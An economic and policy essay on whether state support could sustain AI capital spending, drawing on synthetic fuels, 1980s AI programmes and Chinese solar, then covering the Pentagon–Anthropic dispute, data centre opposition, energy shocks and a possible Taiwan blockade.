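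The AI industry in 2026 is much more like the chip industry in 1980 than in 1962, because the Pentagon is one customer among many and companies like OpenAI don't need it to prove that a market exists.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after two sharp rises in oil prices, to help companies make oil and gas from American coal and shale. It wanted the country to depend less on imported oil. These fuels cost far more than ordinary oil, so companies would build plants only if they expected oil to become much more expensive or the government took on some of the risk. Some experts expected oil to reach $60 a barrel by the end of the decade, according to Time magazine.

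One of the corporation's tools was a price guarantee. For example, if the government guarantees a plant $60 a barrel and the market price is $50, the government pays the missing $10. For a plant that makes 10,000 barrels a day, that comes to about $37 million a year. If the market price falls to $20, the payment rises to $146 million a year. The government pays more as the product loses value, and a guaranteed price for AI computing would have the same problem.

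Congress initially authorised $20 billion for the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*. The goal was to produce synthetic fuel equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and about 2 million by 1992. But at the start of 1983 companies were building only two large plants, according to the magazine *Resources*. Together they would produce 32,000 barrels a day, 6% of the 1987 target. Both had received federal help before the corporation existed, under an interim programme that drew partly on the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service (1983). By 1986 the corporation had put about $1 billion into four projects of its own, according to the Institute for Energy Research, a group that opposes energy subsidies.

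The law said the corporation could close "in no event prior to September 1992", as Resources pointed out when Congress closed it early. Congress took back $7.2 billion in 1984, and in December 1985 President Reagan signed a bill to shut the corporation down. It closed on 18 April 1986. Falling oil prices were the main reason, but budget deficits, environmental objections, poor management and the Reagan administration's longstanding dislike of the corporation also contributed.

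Oil still cost about $27 a barrel when Reagan signed the bill. The price fell by more than half over the next few months, so Congress had given up before the worst of the crash. By 1990 the United States was importing a larger share of its oil than in 1985, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had pushed prices up again. A Treasury official told the Los Angeles Times (1990) the projects had developed technologies that would be useful "if we needed them."

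The largest plant, Great Plains in North Dakota, turned coal into gas. GAO (1985) testified that the project looked profitable when the Energy Department guaranteed its loans, but that the outlook worsened as energy prices fell. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation then approved up to $720 million in price guarantees over ten years. The Energy Department refused to agree because it thought the plant would lose money at the prices of the time. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985) records that the owners defaulted on $1.54 billion of guaranteed loans even though the plant was working well and had met its production targets.

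The department took over the plant from its original owners and in 1988 sold it to a local electricity cooperative for $85 million and a share of future revenue. The plant went on making gas for decades, but taxpayers lost most of the loan.

### Two AI programmes of the 1980s

Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982, hoping to lead the computer industry instead of following American designs. The plan was to build computers that used many processors at once to reason by applying rules of logic. The project cost ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) over ten years and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

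Japan's Fifth Generation project ended roughly on schedule without producing a commercially successful computer. The British computer scientist Philip Treleaven gives the most generous account in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, where he names the plan itself as the most valuable part because it brought together leading experts and built agreement about the future. That is a modest achievement for a project meant to transform computing. But the project also trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, according to a New York Times article that Watkins summarises, and the ministry soon started another research programme.

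The American programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, was partly a response to Japan's. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran it from 1983 to 1993 (Roland and Shiman, 2002, *Strategic Computing*) at a cost of about $1 billion. It was meant to lead to a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army, according to *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology.

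These applications helped get the programme funded. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, was willing to promise Washington specific products. According to the Good Science Project, his colleague Robert Kahn thought this was foolish because nobody knew what the research would find. Cooper was probably right about how to win a budget, but promising specific products also made it easier to see when the research fell short. In the late 1980s, while the Soviet Union still existed, DARPA cut much of its AI work and turned towards faster general-purpose computers.

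Government funding didn't protect AI companies either. Several American firms sold expensive computers built to run Lisp, the main language of AI research, and DARPA's contractors were among their customers. That market began to collapse in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for much less. Sales at Symbolics, the best-known of these firms, began to fall while both national programmes were still running, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

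### Chinese solar panels

China's solar industry grew mainly out of competition between local governments, which wanted jobs, tax revenue and a famous company of their own. The city of Wuxi backed Suntech, which became the world's largest maker of solar panels. *China's Solar-Panel Boom and Bust* (Ball) reports that Suntech paid for its expansion mostly by borrowing from governments and banks. Officials elsewhere offered tax breaks and other subsidies to create rivals. No reliable total exists for this support because it came from so many places and in so many forms.

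By the end of 2011 China had more than 500 solar manufacturers and 80% of the world's production capacity, according to the state magazine Beijing Review (2013). Property developers, dressmakers and food producers had entered the industry. Panel prices fell by 75% as the large manufacturers increased production, according to Nextgov's *Chinese banks force Suntech into bankruptcy* (2013).

In March 2013 Suntech failed to repay $541 million of bonds. Eight Chinese banks then asked a court to put its main Chinese subsidiary into bankruptcy. *Suntech Power*, an analysis by the law firm Weil, puts the subsidiary's debts to Chinese banks at 7.1 billion yuan, or about $1.1 billion. The city of Wuxi agreed to pay to keep the factory running and its 10,000 workers employed, but foreign bondholders had to wait behind domestic creditors, as Greentech Media reported at the time. Another Chinese solar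 company later bought the subsidiary for 3 billion yuan, less than half of what the subsidiary owed the banks.

LDK, another leading manufacturer, failed despite government help. Jiangxi province arranged a 1 billion yuan rescue loan in 2012. By then the company had cut at least 8,000 jobs but still employed about 4,500 people in one city. LDK later defaulted on its bonds. When it filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States in 2014, it had $1.13 billion of debt and $510 million of assets, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. An employee of one of its lenders told Caixin Global (2017) that banks want to lend to industry champions and sometimes misjudge them as a result.

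The industry as a whole kept growing. China made about 27 gigawatts of solar panels in 2013 and nearly 600 in 2024. One reason is that Beijing paid generously for solar power at home, which gave the surviving manufacturers new customers when the United States and Europe put tariffs on Chinese panels. Another is that panels had become cheap enough to sell almost anywhere.

But growth has not made the industry reliably profitable. Longi, one of the largest manufacturers, lost 8.6 billion yuan in 2024, a record year for output.

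Of the four cases, solar is the best evidence that state commitment can sustain investment whatever the returns. China's local AI data centres have a similar history, in which many officials copied one another and banks were reluctant to admit losses. The US government has no equivalent of several hundred cities with friendly banks, so the solar case is less reassuring for American AI companies.

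### How large were these programmes?

People often compare AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and with Apollo. TechRadar cites a Reuters estimate that investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013, compared with about $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo in today's money. Peak spending as a share of GDP is a fairer measure, because the American economy was much smaller during the Manhattan Project.

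| Spending | Year | Share of GDP | Who mostly paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1946 (peak) | 0.4% | US government |
| Apollo | 1966 (peak) | 0.4% | US government |
| Federal energy research | 1980 (peak) | 0.1% | US government |
| Government purchases of integrated circuits | 1968 | 0.01% | US government |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Yearly average | 0.005% | US government |
| Strategic Computing | Yearly average | 0.002% | US government |
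| Fifth Generation | Yearly average | 0.001% | Japanese government |
| Telecom build-out | 2000 (peak) | 1.2% | Companies |
| Hyperscalers' capex | 2026 | About 2% | Companies |

The top three figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, and the next four are rough calculations from the costs above. The telecom figure comes from Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026). The 2026 estimate, reported by Fortune (2026) in February, is from Slok's employer, Apollo Global Management, an asset manager unrelated to the Apollo program. The companies have since raised their spending plans. Slok reports that analysts expect hyperscaler capex to reach about 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029.

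*AI Bubble or Boom?* (Boultwood, 2025) also compares AI with the two government projects, but it uses the projects' share of GDP (0.4%) and AI's contribution to economic growth (1.1%). These numbers aren't comparable, because growth measures the change in GDP from one year to the next.

AI capex takes about five times the share of the economy that Apollo took at its peak, and nearly all of it is private money. If the federal government spent 0.4% of GDP on AI, that would be about $130 billion a year. The Pentagon's request for 2027, which Congress looks unlikely to grant, would come to only 0.15% of GDP even if the department spent it all in one year.

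If companies cut this year's capex by a third, $255 billion of spending would disappear. An AI programme as large as Apollo would replace about half of that if its $130 billion were spent directly on data centres. But Washington would have to sustain the funding, and the Congressional Research Service found that funding rose rapidly and then fell rapidly in each of the three federal programmes at the top of the table.

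### Support that ended before the threat

Funding for the Apollo program fell even though the rivalry that prompted it continued. President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union had put the first man into orbit. Funding peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, almost two decades before the Cold War ended.

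Gisler and Sornette (2008), in *Bubbles in Society*, conclude that the Cold War cannot fully explain Apollo. They correctly note that the money stopped while the rivalry continued. They call Apollo a "societal bubble", in which politicians, engineers and the public encouraged one another to take risks that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis wouldn't have justified. Even Kennedy had doubts about the cost, and in 1963 he proposed a joint Moon mission with the Soviets. Gisler and Sornette think such bubbles benefit society by leading people to attempt things they would otherwise consider too risky. This is hard to test, partly because Apollo is a famous success and they studied no comparable failure in the same depth.

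The same happened with synthetic fuel. The country still depended on foreign oil, but voters and politicians worried less about that dependence once petrol was cheap.

A supporter of the strong claim could reply that Apollo had a fixed goal. Once Americans had walked on the Moon, further landings added little, whereas a government can always want a better AI model than its rival's. That is a fair objection, and the difference may make support for AI last longer. The Minuteman missile is a better precedent for AI in this respect. The Air Force put the first ones on alert in 1962 and still has about 400 of a later version, because nuclear deterrence is also a continuing goal.

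But the government is the only customer for nuclear missiles, and it decides how many it needs. According to the Congressional Research Service, energy research did worse than Apollo and the Manhattan Project partly because the government was the customer for bombs and Moon rockets, while new energy technologies had to win over private buyers who cared about price. Most of AI's customers are private too. The Pentagon may well buy AI for the next sixty years, but it will buy what it needs for defence, which is probably much less than the companies are building.

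### Why cheap technology can ruin its investors

Great Plains kept making gas and Suntech's factory kept making panels, but this did not help the people who had paid for them. Similarly, the fibre-optic cables laid during the dot-com boom stayed in use without helping their original investors. A collapse in price can keep a technology in use while ruining the people who invested early.

If the price of renting AI chips fell by 75%, as the price of solar panels did, the small data centre's revenue would drop from $323 million a year to about $81 million. The owner would keep it open, because running it costs $50 million a year. But the remaining $31 million a year, over the chips' five-year life, would be worth only about $117 million today, less than a tenth of the $1.33 billion that the data centre cost.

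Subsidies kept weak solar manufacturers producing, which lowered the prices that strong manufacturers could charge too. Similarly, if Beijing or Washington pays to keep open data centres that would otherwise close, private owners will have to compete with them.

Governments also chose whom to protect. Wuxi put its workers and its factory well ahead of foreign bondholders. American officials would have different priorities, but Great Plains suggests that they too can take over a useful plant without rescuing its owners.

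### How much can four cases show?

Only three of the four cases test the strong claim. Private demand for integrated circuits arrived within a few years, so it is unclear how long the government would have supported chipmakers without it. Returns disappointed in synthetic fuel, 1980s AI and solar panels. American support for synthetic fuel and AI shrank, Japan finished the AI project it had planned, and Chinese support for solar panels continued. These results are too mixed to estimate how likely governments are to keep supporting AI if returns disappoint.

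The choice of cases matters too, because four cases like Concorde and Airbus would have made the strong claim look much better supported. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, in 1962, under a treaty that made it hard for either to withdraw. They carried on after most airlines had cancelled their orders, and only 14 of the aircraft ever entered airline service. European governments also supported Airbus through about two decades of losses, and it became one of the world's two leading makers of large airliners.

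The Synthetic Fuels Corporation shows that a state can abandon a technology it has called vital to national security, even when the law seems to forbid it. Concorde and Chinese solar show that a state can also keep backing a technology for many years. Concorde's treaty and China's local governments both made it difficult for any one politician to stop the spending. American support for AI looks more like the support for synthetic fuel, because it depends on yearly budgets and on a president who can change his mind.

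The difference in scale may matter most. Britain and France could afford Concorde's losses because the project was a small part of their economies. No government in these cases had to replace private investment worth 0.8% of GDP, as the US government would if American companies cut their AI spending by a third.

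## Can politics also cut AI investment?

Governments can cut AI investment as well as support it, often for the same reasons. The Pentagon considers AI vital in war, so it wants to decide how soldiers use it, and weapons factories compete with data centres for electricity. So far, politics has delayed or moved projects, but total spending has kept rising. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could do far more damage, because it might cut off the supply of most advanced chips within weeks.

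### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax them. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

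Hegseth implied that companies doing business with the military could no longer do business with Anthropic. That could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing and have Pentagon contracts. Anthropic replied that the law covers only the use of Claude within Pentagon contracts. The formal letter of 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

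The government had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under the other law, which lets an agency exclude a supplier if somebody might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract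 allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

The Pentagon has a good reason not to rely on software that may refuse a task mid-operation. But it could have bought from another supplier, and "supply-chain risk" is an odd term for a limit the supplier had written into the contract. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the term's meaning and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to Anthropic's competitors.

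On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion remains in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The commercial damage is hard to see so far. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, warns of serious harm to its reputation however the litigation ends. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also fears customers will delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. A prospectus has to include such warnings about what might happen. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion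 in the third quarter, 45% more than three months earlier. He thinks growth slowed mainly because customers were less impressed by Anthropic's recent models, and doesn't blame the Pentagon.

Nervous customers could still cost Anthropic far more than the lost contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. If they cut their purchases by 5%, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion a year.

The effect on total AI investment is probably even smaller. When the Pentagon moved work from Anthropic to OpenAI, the work still required computers. But investors may demand a higher return from every developer if they expect more clashes between the government and developers. During the June export controls on Anthropic's models, Fortune quoted David Linthicum, a cloud analyst who expected the company to settle within 48 hours and then face the same trouble six weeks later.

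### Opposition to data centres

Data centres have become unpopular with their neighbours. Collins (2026), in *70% of Americans don’t want data centers built nearby*, also reports that authorities are using eminent domain, the power to make owners sell their land, to build infrastructure for data centres. This may speed up a project, but it is unlikely to reduce opposition to later ones.

State governments have begun to restrict new data centres. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, which stops new hyperscale data centres for a year. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a pause on new projects because he feared the grid would become unreliable, and Pennsylvania added environmental requirements in August. *Trump defends AI data center buildout amid pushback* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Abbott as saying that data centre operators "basically dug their own grave".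 New York's Democratic governor and Texas's Republican one adopted much the same policy within weeks of each other, so a change of party in Washington is unlikely to end the opposition.

Trump says communities that refuse data centres are making a mistake because they lose jobs and tax revenue. His argument about taxes is stronger than his argument about jobs. OpenAI expects its planned Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years but only about 2,500 permanent ones. The campus's power plant and transmission lines alone should cost $37 billion, or almost $15 million for each permanent job.

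Local opponents blocked $18 billion of data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs. For the following three months, it counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed. These figures predate the state restrictions. They also include the full value of projects that companies would have built over many years, and some of those projects will have moved elsewhere. Total capex kept rising during this period.

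A moratorium usually costs a company less than a late refusal. A company that hasn't started building in New York can move its plans to Ohio and lose little besides time and the cost of planning. But the small data centre would lose $52 million if its finished building and power supply sat idle for a year. Moving gets harder as more states impose limits, and Texas matters more than New York because it has been one of the easiest places to build.

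### Why federal powers don't settle it

Trump's Defense Production Act determinations can help pay for transformers and power lines, but they leave open who pays if a utility builds for a data centre that never opens. Sofi argues that this question is becoming a separate constraint. Federal regulators and regional grid operators control the wholesale side of the electricity system, while states largely control household rates and local distribution, so no single body controls both. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, justified her moratorium partly by saying that residents shouldn't pay for infrastructure built for customers who might never arrive.

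That worry is reasonable because planned demand is overstated. A developer may propose the same data centre to several utilities but build it only once, so adding up the requests counts it several times. The grid operator PJM now screens requests for duplicates. Its region has 48.5 gigawatts of planned data centres, equal to about 30% of its peak demand in summer 2025.

The money involved matters much more to voters than to AI companies. PJM's last auction set a price of $333.44 per megawatt per day for keeping power plants available. At that price, the small data centre, with its 30 megawatts, would pay about $3.7 million a year, 1% of the revenue it needs. The market monitor estimates that data centres added $6.5 billion to the auction's cost, or $97 for each of the 67 million people in the region. Businesses pay some of that, but families can still notice a higher bill. Without the auction's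 price limits, the monitor thinks the total cost would have been $26.3 billion instead of $16.4 billion.

A president could also use national security as a reason to hold data centres back. If the country had to mobilise for a major war, factories making munitions and drones would need much more power from the grid that data centres use. Sofi cites research from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that PJM's region has 55% of American titanium capacity, half of the aluminium and 31% of the steel.

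In October 2026 the federal government showed how that might begin. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed an emergency order for PJM's region that ran from 13 to 16 October (Mark, 2026, *Federal government declares power grid emergency across 13 states and D.C.*). It allowed the distributor to move large customers to back-up power if needed (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Four days of diesel for the small data centre might cost about $1 million, which is trivial for its owner.

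A permanent rule would matter more, because lenders would have to treat a data centre's power supply as less reliable than a factory's. Federal regulators have so far refused to impose one. In the same week, they rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden during power shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*). That decision protects AI investment for now, but it also gives states another reason to impose their own limits.

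### Calls for a slowdown

AI company leaders have called for a slowdown. Amodei argued in an essay for slowing the development of the most advanced models, weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). He also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

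The subscribers' suspicion makes economic sense, whatever the court decides. A model that leads the field for two years has much longer to earn back its training costs than one that a competitor overtakes in four months. An agreed slowdown could therefore raise developers' profits while reducing their spending on training. It would do less to reduce spending on the data centres that run finished models for customers.

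Investors don't seem to have expected a slowdown. Nvidia's shares reached a record in October, and the largest spenders were still increasing their capital expenditure. Many other things moved markets that autumn, so this is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a binding limit. They had good reason to doubt a voluntary limit. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use its models to build better ones.

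A slowdown that cut investment would probably need a law, or an agreement between the United States and China. Countries also fear losing to a competitor, which is one of the main reasons governments support AI.

### What the Iran war has done so far

The war between the United States and Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March. Emirati officials now plan smaller, fortified sites, which will probably make each unit of computing more expensive, and insurers will presumably charge more too. Companies that only want cheap power now have less reason to build in the Gulf.

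The war also disrupted energy supplies. In early October, G7 governments were still planning to release diesel and other reserves, although September shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz were the highest since the war began, according to headlines in Business Standard.

Expensive energy has tended to reduce American technology investment. *AI capex cycle*, a March analysis by the insurer Allianz, found a correlation of about −30% between severe energy price changes and technology capex. One reason is that expensive energy raises inflation, and then interest rates. Allianz also observed investors selling highly valued technology shares as tensions in the Middle East rose. But it judged the AI build-out "war-proof for now", because hyperscalers had large cash reserves and strong demand.

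That judgement has held up well. Allianz expected hyperscalers to spend about $575 billion in 2026, and the four largest alone now plan to spend at least $720 billion. Some of the increase reflects higher prices for chips and memory, so it overstates how much more they are building. The fall in technology shares was also temporary, and Nvidia's record came seven months into the war.

The small data centre helps explain why. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would spend about $21 million a year on electricity, so doubling the price would add only 6% to the revenue it needs. A 50% rise in the price of its chips would add $106 million a year, or 33%. Allianz reports that chip costs rose by about 50% in the first quarter and warns that another such rise could delay projects. The memory shortage was probably the main cause, but war can make the shortage worse. Chip factories use helium, much of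 which comes from Qatar, and South Korea and Taiwan import gas from the Gulf. Allianz thought AI companies faced little immediate risk because chipmakers give their orders priority. If so, makers of phones and cars would run short of chips first.

### A blockade of Taiwan

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would be a much greater danger. Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors in 2019, according to a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. China could halt production without bombing the factories or stopping every cargo plane, because the factories need reliable power and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Taiwan gets over 40% of its electricity from gas and stores less than two weeks' supply of gas.

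Several groups have estimated the cost of losing Taiwan's chips:

| Estimate | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Taiwan's contract chipmakers stop for a year | Electronics makers lose $490 billion of revenue |
| US International Trade Commission staff, 2023 | A large disruption to manufacturing in Taiwan | American prices for logic chips rise by up to 59% |
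| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | A blockade without a war | World GDP falls by 5% in the first year |

All three predate most of the AI boom and probably understate what is at stake today. Nvidia alone now sells about $460 billion of products a year at its latest quarterly rate, almost as much as the first estimate for the whole electronics industry. The 59% figure seems low for AI chips, because customers can't easily switch to anything else.

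If a blockade stopped 90% of chip and server deliveries, AI capex would fall by roughly $34 billion a month once existing stocks ran out. This assumes that chips and servers make up 60% of this year's $765 billion in capex, the same share as in the small data centre's cost. That is about $460 billion a year, or $38 billion a month. After seven or eight months of shortage, the loss would reach $255 billion, a third of this year's capex. Construction would probably slow too, since companies would have little reason to finish buildings they couldn't equip.

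Other factories couldn't fill the gap quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, began producing Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025, but at first it had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, the final stage, which joins the processor to its memory. The Boston study estimated that replacing Taiwan's capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion.

In a blockade, Nvidia would have few chips to sell, but the chips already in data centres would become scarcer and perhaps more valuable, which isn't what usually happens when a bubble bursts. If rental prices rose by half, the small data centre would earn about $485 million a year instead of $323 million. A deep global recession could easily wipe out that gain by reducing demand, and the chips would keep ageing without replacements. Still, forecasters shouldn't take a collapse in capex during a blockade as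 proof that customers had stopped wanting AI.

### Would a crash loosen chip controls and weaken Taiwan?

A crash could itself change foreign policy, according to War on the Rocks' *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (2025). Its author, Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that a fall in AI markets would strengthen China's hand. He doesn't treat a crash as inevitable, or even necessarily likely. His argument has four steps:

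1. AI shares and investment fall, which causes a recession and makes trade with China more attractive to American politicians.
2. Demand for chips collapses, leaving a glut, and chipmakers lobby for permission to sell more of them to China.
3. Washington loosens its export controls, perhaps starting with chips for running models and later including those for training them.
4. Taiwan loses influence because its chips are less valuable, and Washington offers Beijing concessions over the island in return for economic help.

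The recession is plausible, since AI investment has contributed so much to American growth. It is less clear that China could help. American politicians might want Beijing to buy more soybeans and aircraft, but a fall in AI spending would hurt Chinese exporters too, so Beijing would also need a deal.

Chipmakers would almost certainly lobby for looser export controls if demand weakened. In the earlier example, lifting the controls raises Nvidia's sales by 21% when demand is weak and not at all in a shortage. Chipmakers were already asking for looser controls in 2025, when they had plenty of other customers.

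The Trump administration has already moved to loosen chip controls without a market crash. Webster's article appeared on 28 November 2025, and less than two weeks later Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip that Webster had warned against selling. This supports Webster's view that the administration will give up security for money, but it weakens the link between such decisions and a market fall. A year later the administration tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, while Nvidia was earning record revenue. Policy seems to depend at least as much on Trump's negotiations with Beijing and on who is advising him as on the market.

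China might not buy many chips either, because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20. In a glut, China could hold out for low prices on Blackwell chips and buy just enough for its best developers while continuing to protect Huawei. Nvidia would then gain much less than the 21% in the example. American AI developers might lose more than Nvidia gained, because their Chinese competitors would get good chips.

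There is less evidence for Webster's fears about Taiwan. In 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded, the United States committed to selling Taiwan defensive weapons. Webster himself says the island's location matters to the balance of power in Asia regardless of its chips. A glut of AI chips wouldn't end American dependence on Taiwan either, because phones, cars and weapons would still need chips from its factories. But it would leave American companies with enough spare AI chips to get through a short blockade, which might make Washington slightly less anxious to prevent one.

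A crash would also hurt Taiwan. The chip industry accounted for 13–15% of its GDP in 2023, before most of the boom, and employed about 317,000 people. Tax revenue would shrink just as the government was trying to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP by 2030. Beijing might see this as an opportunity even if Washington offered it nothing.

Each step also depends on the ones before it, so a deal over Taiwan is much less likely than a campaign to sell China more chips. Webster wants Congress to set minimum chip controls that no president could loosen without its approval. Such a law would be easier to pass during a boom, when Nvidia has other customers, than after a crash.

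## Do bubble forecasts leave governments out, and how could they include them?

Most forecasters of an AI bubble mention governments, but few include them in their calculations. They usually say that politics could start a fall, or warn that indebted governments could do little to soften one. In a simple forecast with illustrative probabilities, adding governments changes the chance of a large fall in investment by only a few percentage points, and the chance that customers don't pay enough has a much larger effect.

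### What forecasters say about governments

The newest official assessments come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank of England. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) summarise the IMF's October report on financial stability in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. The Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November. Capital Economics, a research firm, published the undated note *Rising geopolitical tensions could prick the AI bubble*. ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank, reports what Goldman Sachs's share analysts thought in October 2025. The table compares these sources with the work of Allianz, Wang and Chen, and Matsuoka.

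| Assessment | What it measures | Conclusion | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF (Vamvakidis and Wu), October 2026 | Debt, circular deals and the strength of banks | An AI correction is one of three main risks to markets | Have little room to help, and their own debts could start a fall |
| Bank of England, November 2026 | Borrowing and the links between lenders | Trouble in one market is increasingly likely to spread | Are less able to respond to shocks |
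| Allianz, March 2026 | Investors' positions and credit spreads | Moderate bubble pressure | Support investment, though war is a drag |
| Capital Economics, undated | Geopolitical events | Two kinds of event could end the bubble | Could trigger a fall |
| Goldman Sachs (in ORF Middle East), October 2025 | Share valuations and deal volumes | Not yet a bubble | None |
| Wang and Chen, May 2026 | Value, price patterns, hype and payback | Bubble-like in some parts of the industry | Important, but outside the model |
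| Matsuoka, July 2026 | Whether demand can pay for new data centres | 25% chance of a crash | 12% chance of a geopolitical split |

The IMF's main worry is that AI companies finance one another. Vamvakidis and Wu describe 14 such deals since 2023, which exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a developer that received this money got into trouble, its investors would lose expected sales, their shares in it would fall, and the debt behind the deals would be worth less. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, reports that Wu calls this a "triple whammy".

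In the IMF's account, governments are mostly a weakness, because high debt, inflation and borrowing costs leave them much less room to support the economy than in the past. 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, adds that investment in AI companies is helping to offset the drag from geopolitical tension. This is almost the reverse of the view that politics is supporting AI.

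Government borrowing can also lower AI share prices directly, because investors demand a higher return on shares when safe government bonds pay more. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and the payment will grow by 5% a year forever. If investors want an 8% return, the share is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.05), or about $33. If they want 9%, it is worth $25, a quarter less. A similar rise would reduce the value of the chips in the small data centre by less than 3%, because they earn back their cost within five years. A government that borrowed heavily to support AI could therefore hurt AI shareholders, although it would have to borrow far more than anyone has proposed so far.

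The Bank of England also warns that rising government debt leaves states less able to respond to shocks. It estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The backstops the Bank discusses are private promises by hyperscalers to cover other companies' debts. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, named another political risk in November when he warned that AI investment could cause instability if public trust weakens, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

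Neither institution predicts a rescue of AI companies, but that is weak evidence that none would come. Hinting at a rescue would encourage the borrowing that officials are warning about, so they have good reason not to mention one even if they expect it.

Allianz gives governments the most positive role. Its AI Bubble Risk Monitor showed moderate pressure in March, with investors less exuberant than before but lenders more nervous about companies' debts. Allianz thought public investment was accelerating because governments wanted digital sovereignty, and cited Germany's plan to double its data centre capacity by 2030 as an example of the sector's momentum. It didn't estimate how much of the build-out depends on public money. Since Gulf funds and allied governments pay for only about 4% of global AI investment, this support could grow a lot without changing the total much.

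Capital Economics considers only the geopolitical dangers. It thinks further US–China decoupling, or a sharp rise in tension over Taiwan, could end the bubble even without a full conflict. Decoupling would have to go much further than the export controls so far, because AI investment has grown rapidly under them. Tension over Taiwan is a more convincing trigger, since investors might sell AI shares long before a blockade stopped chip shipments.

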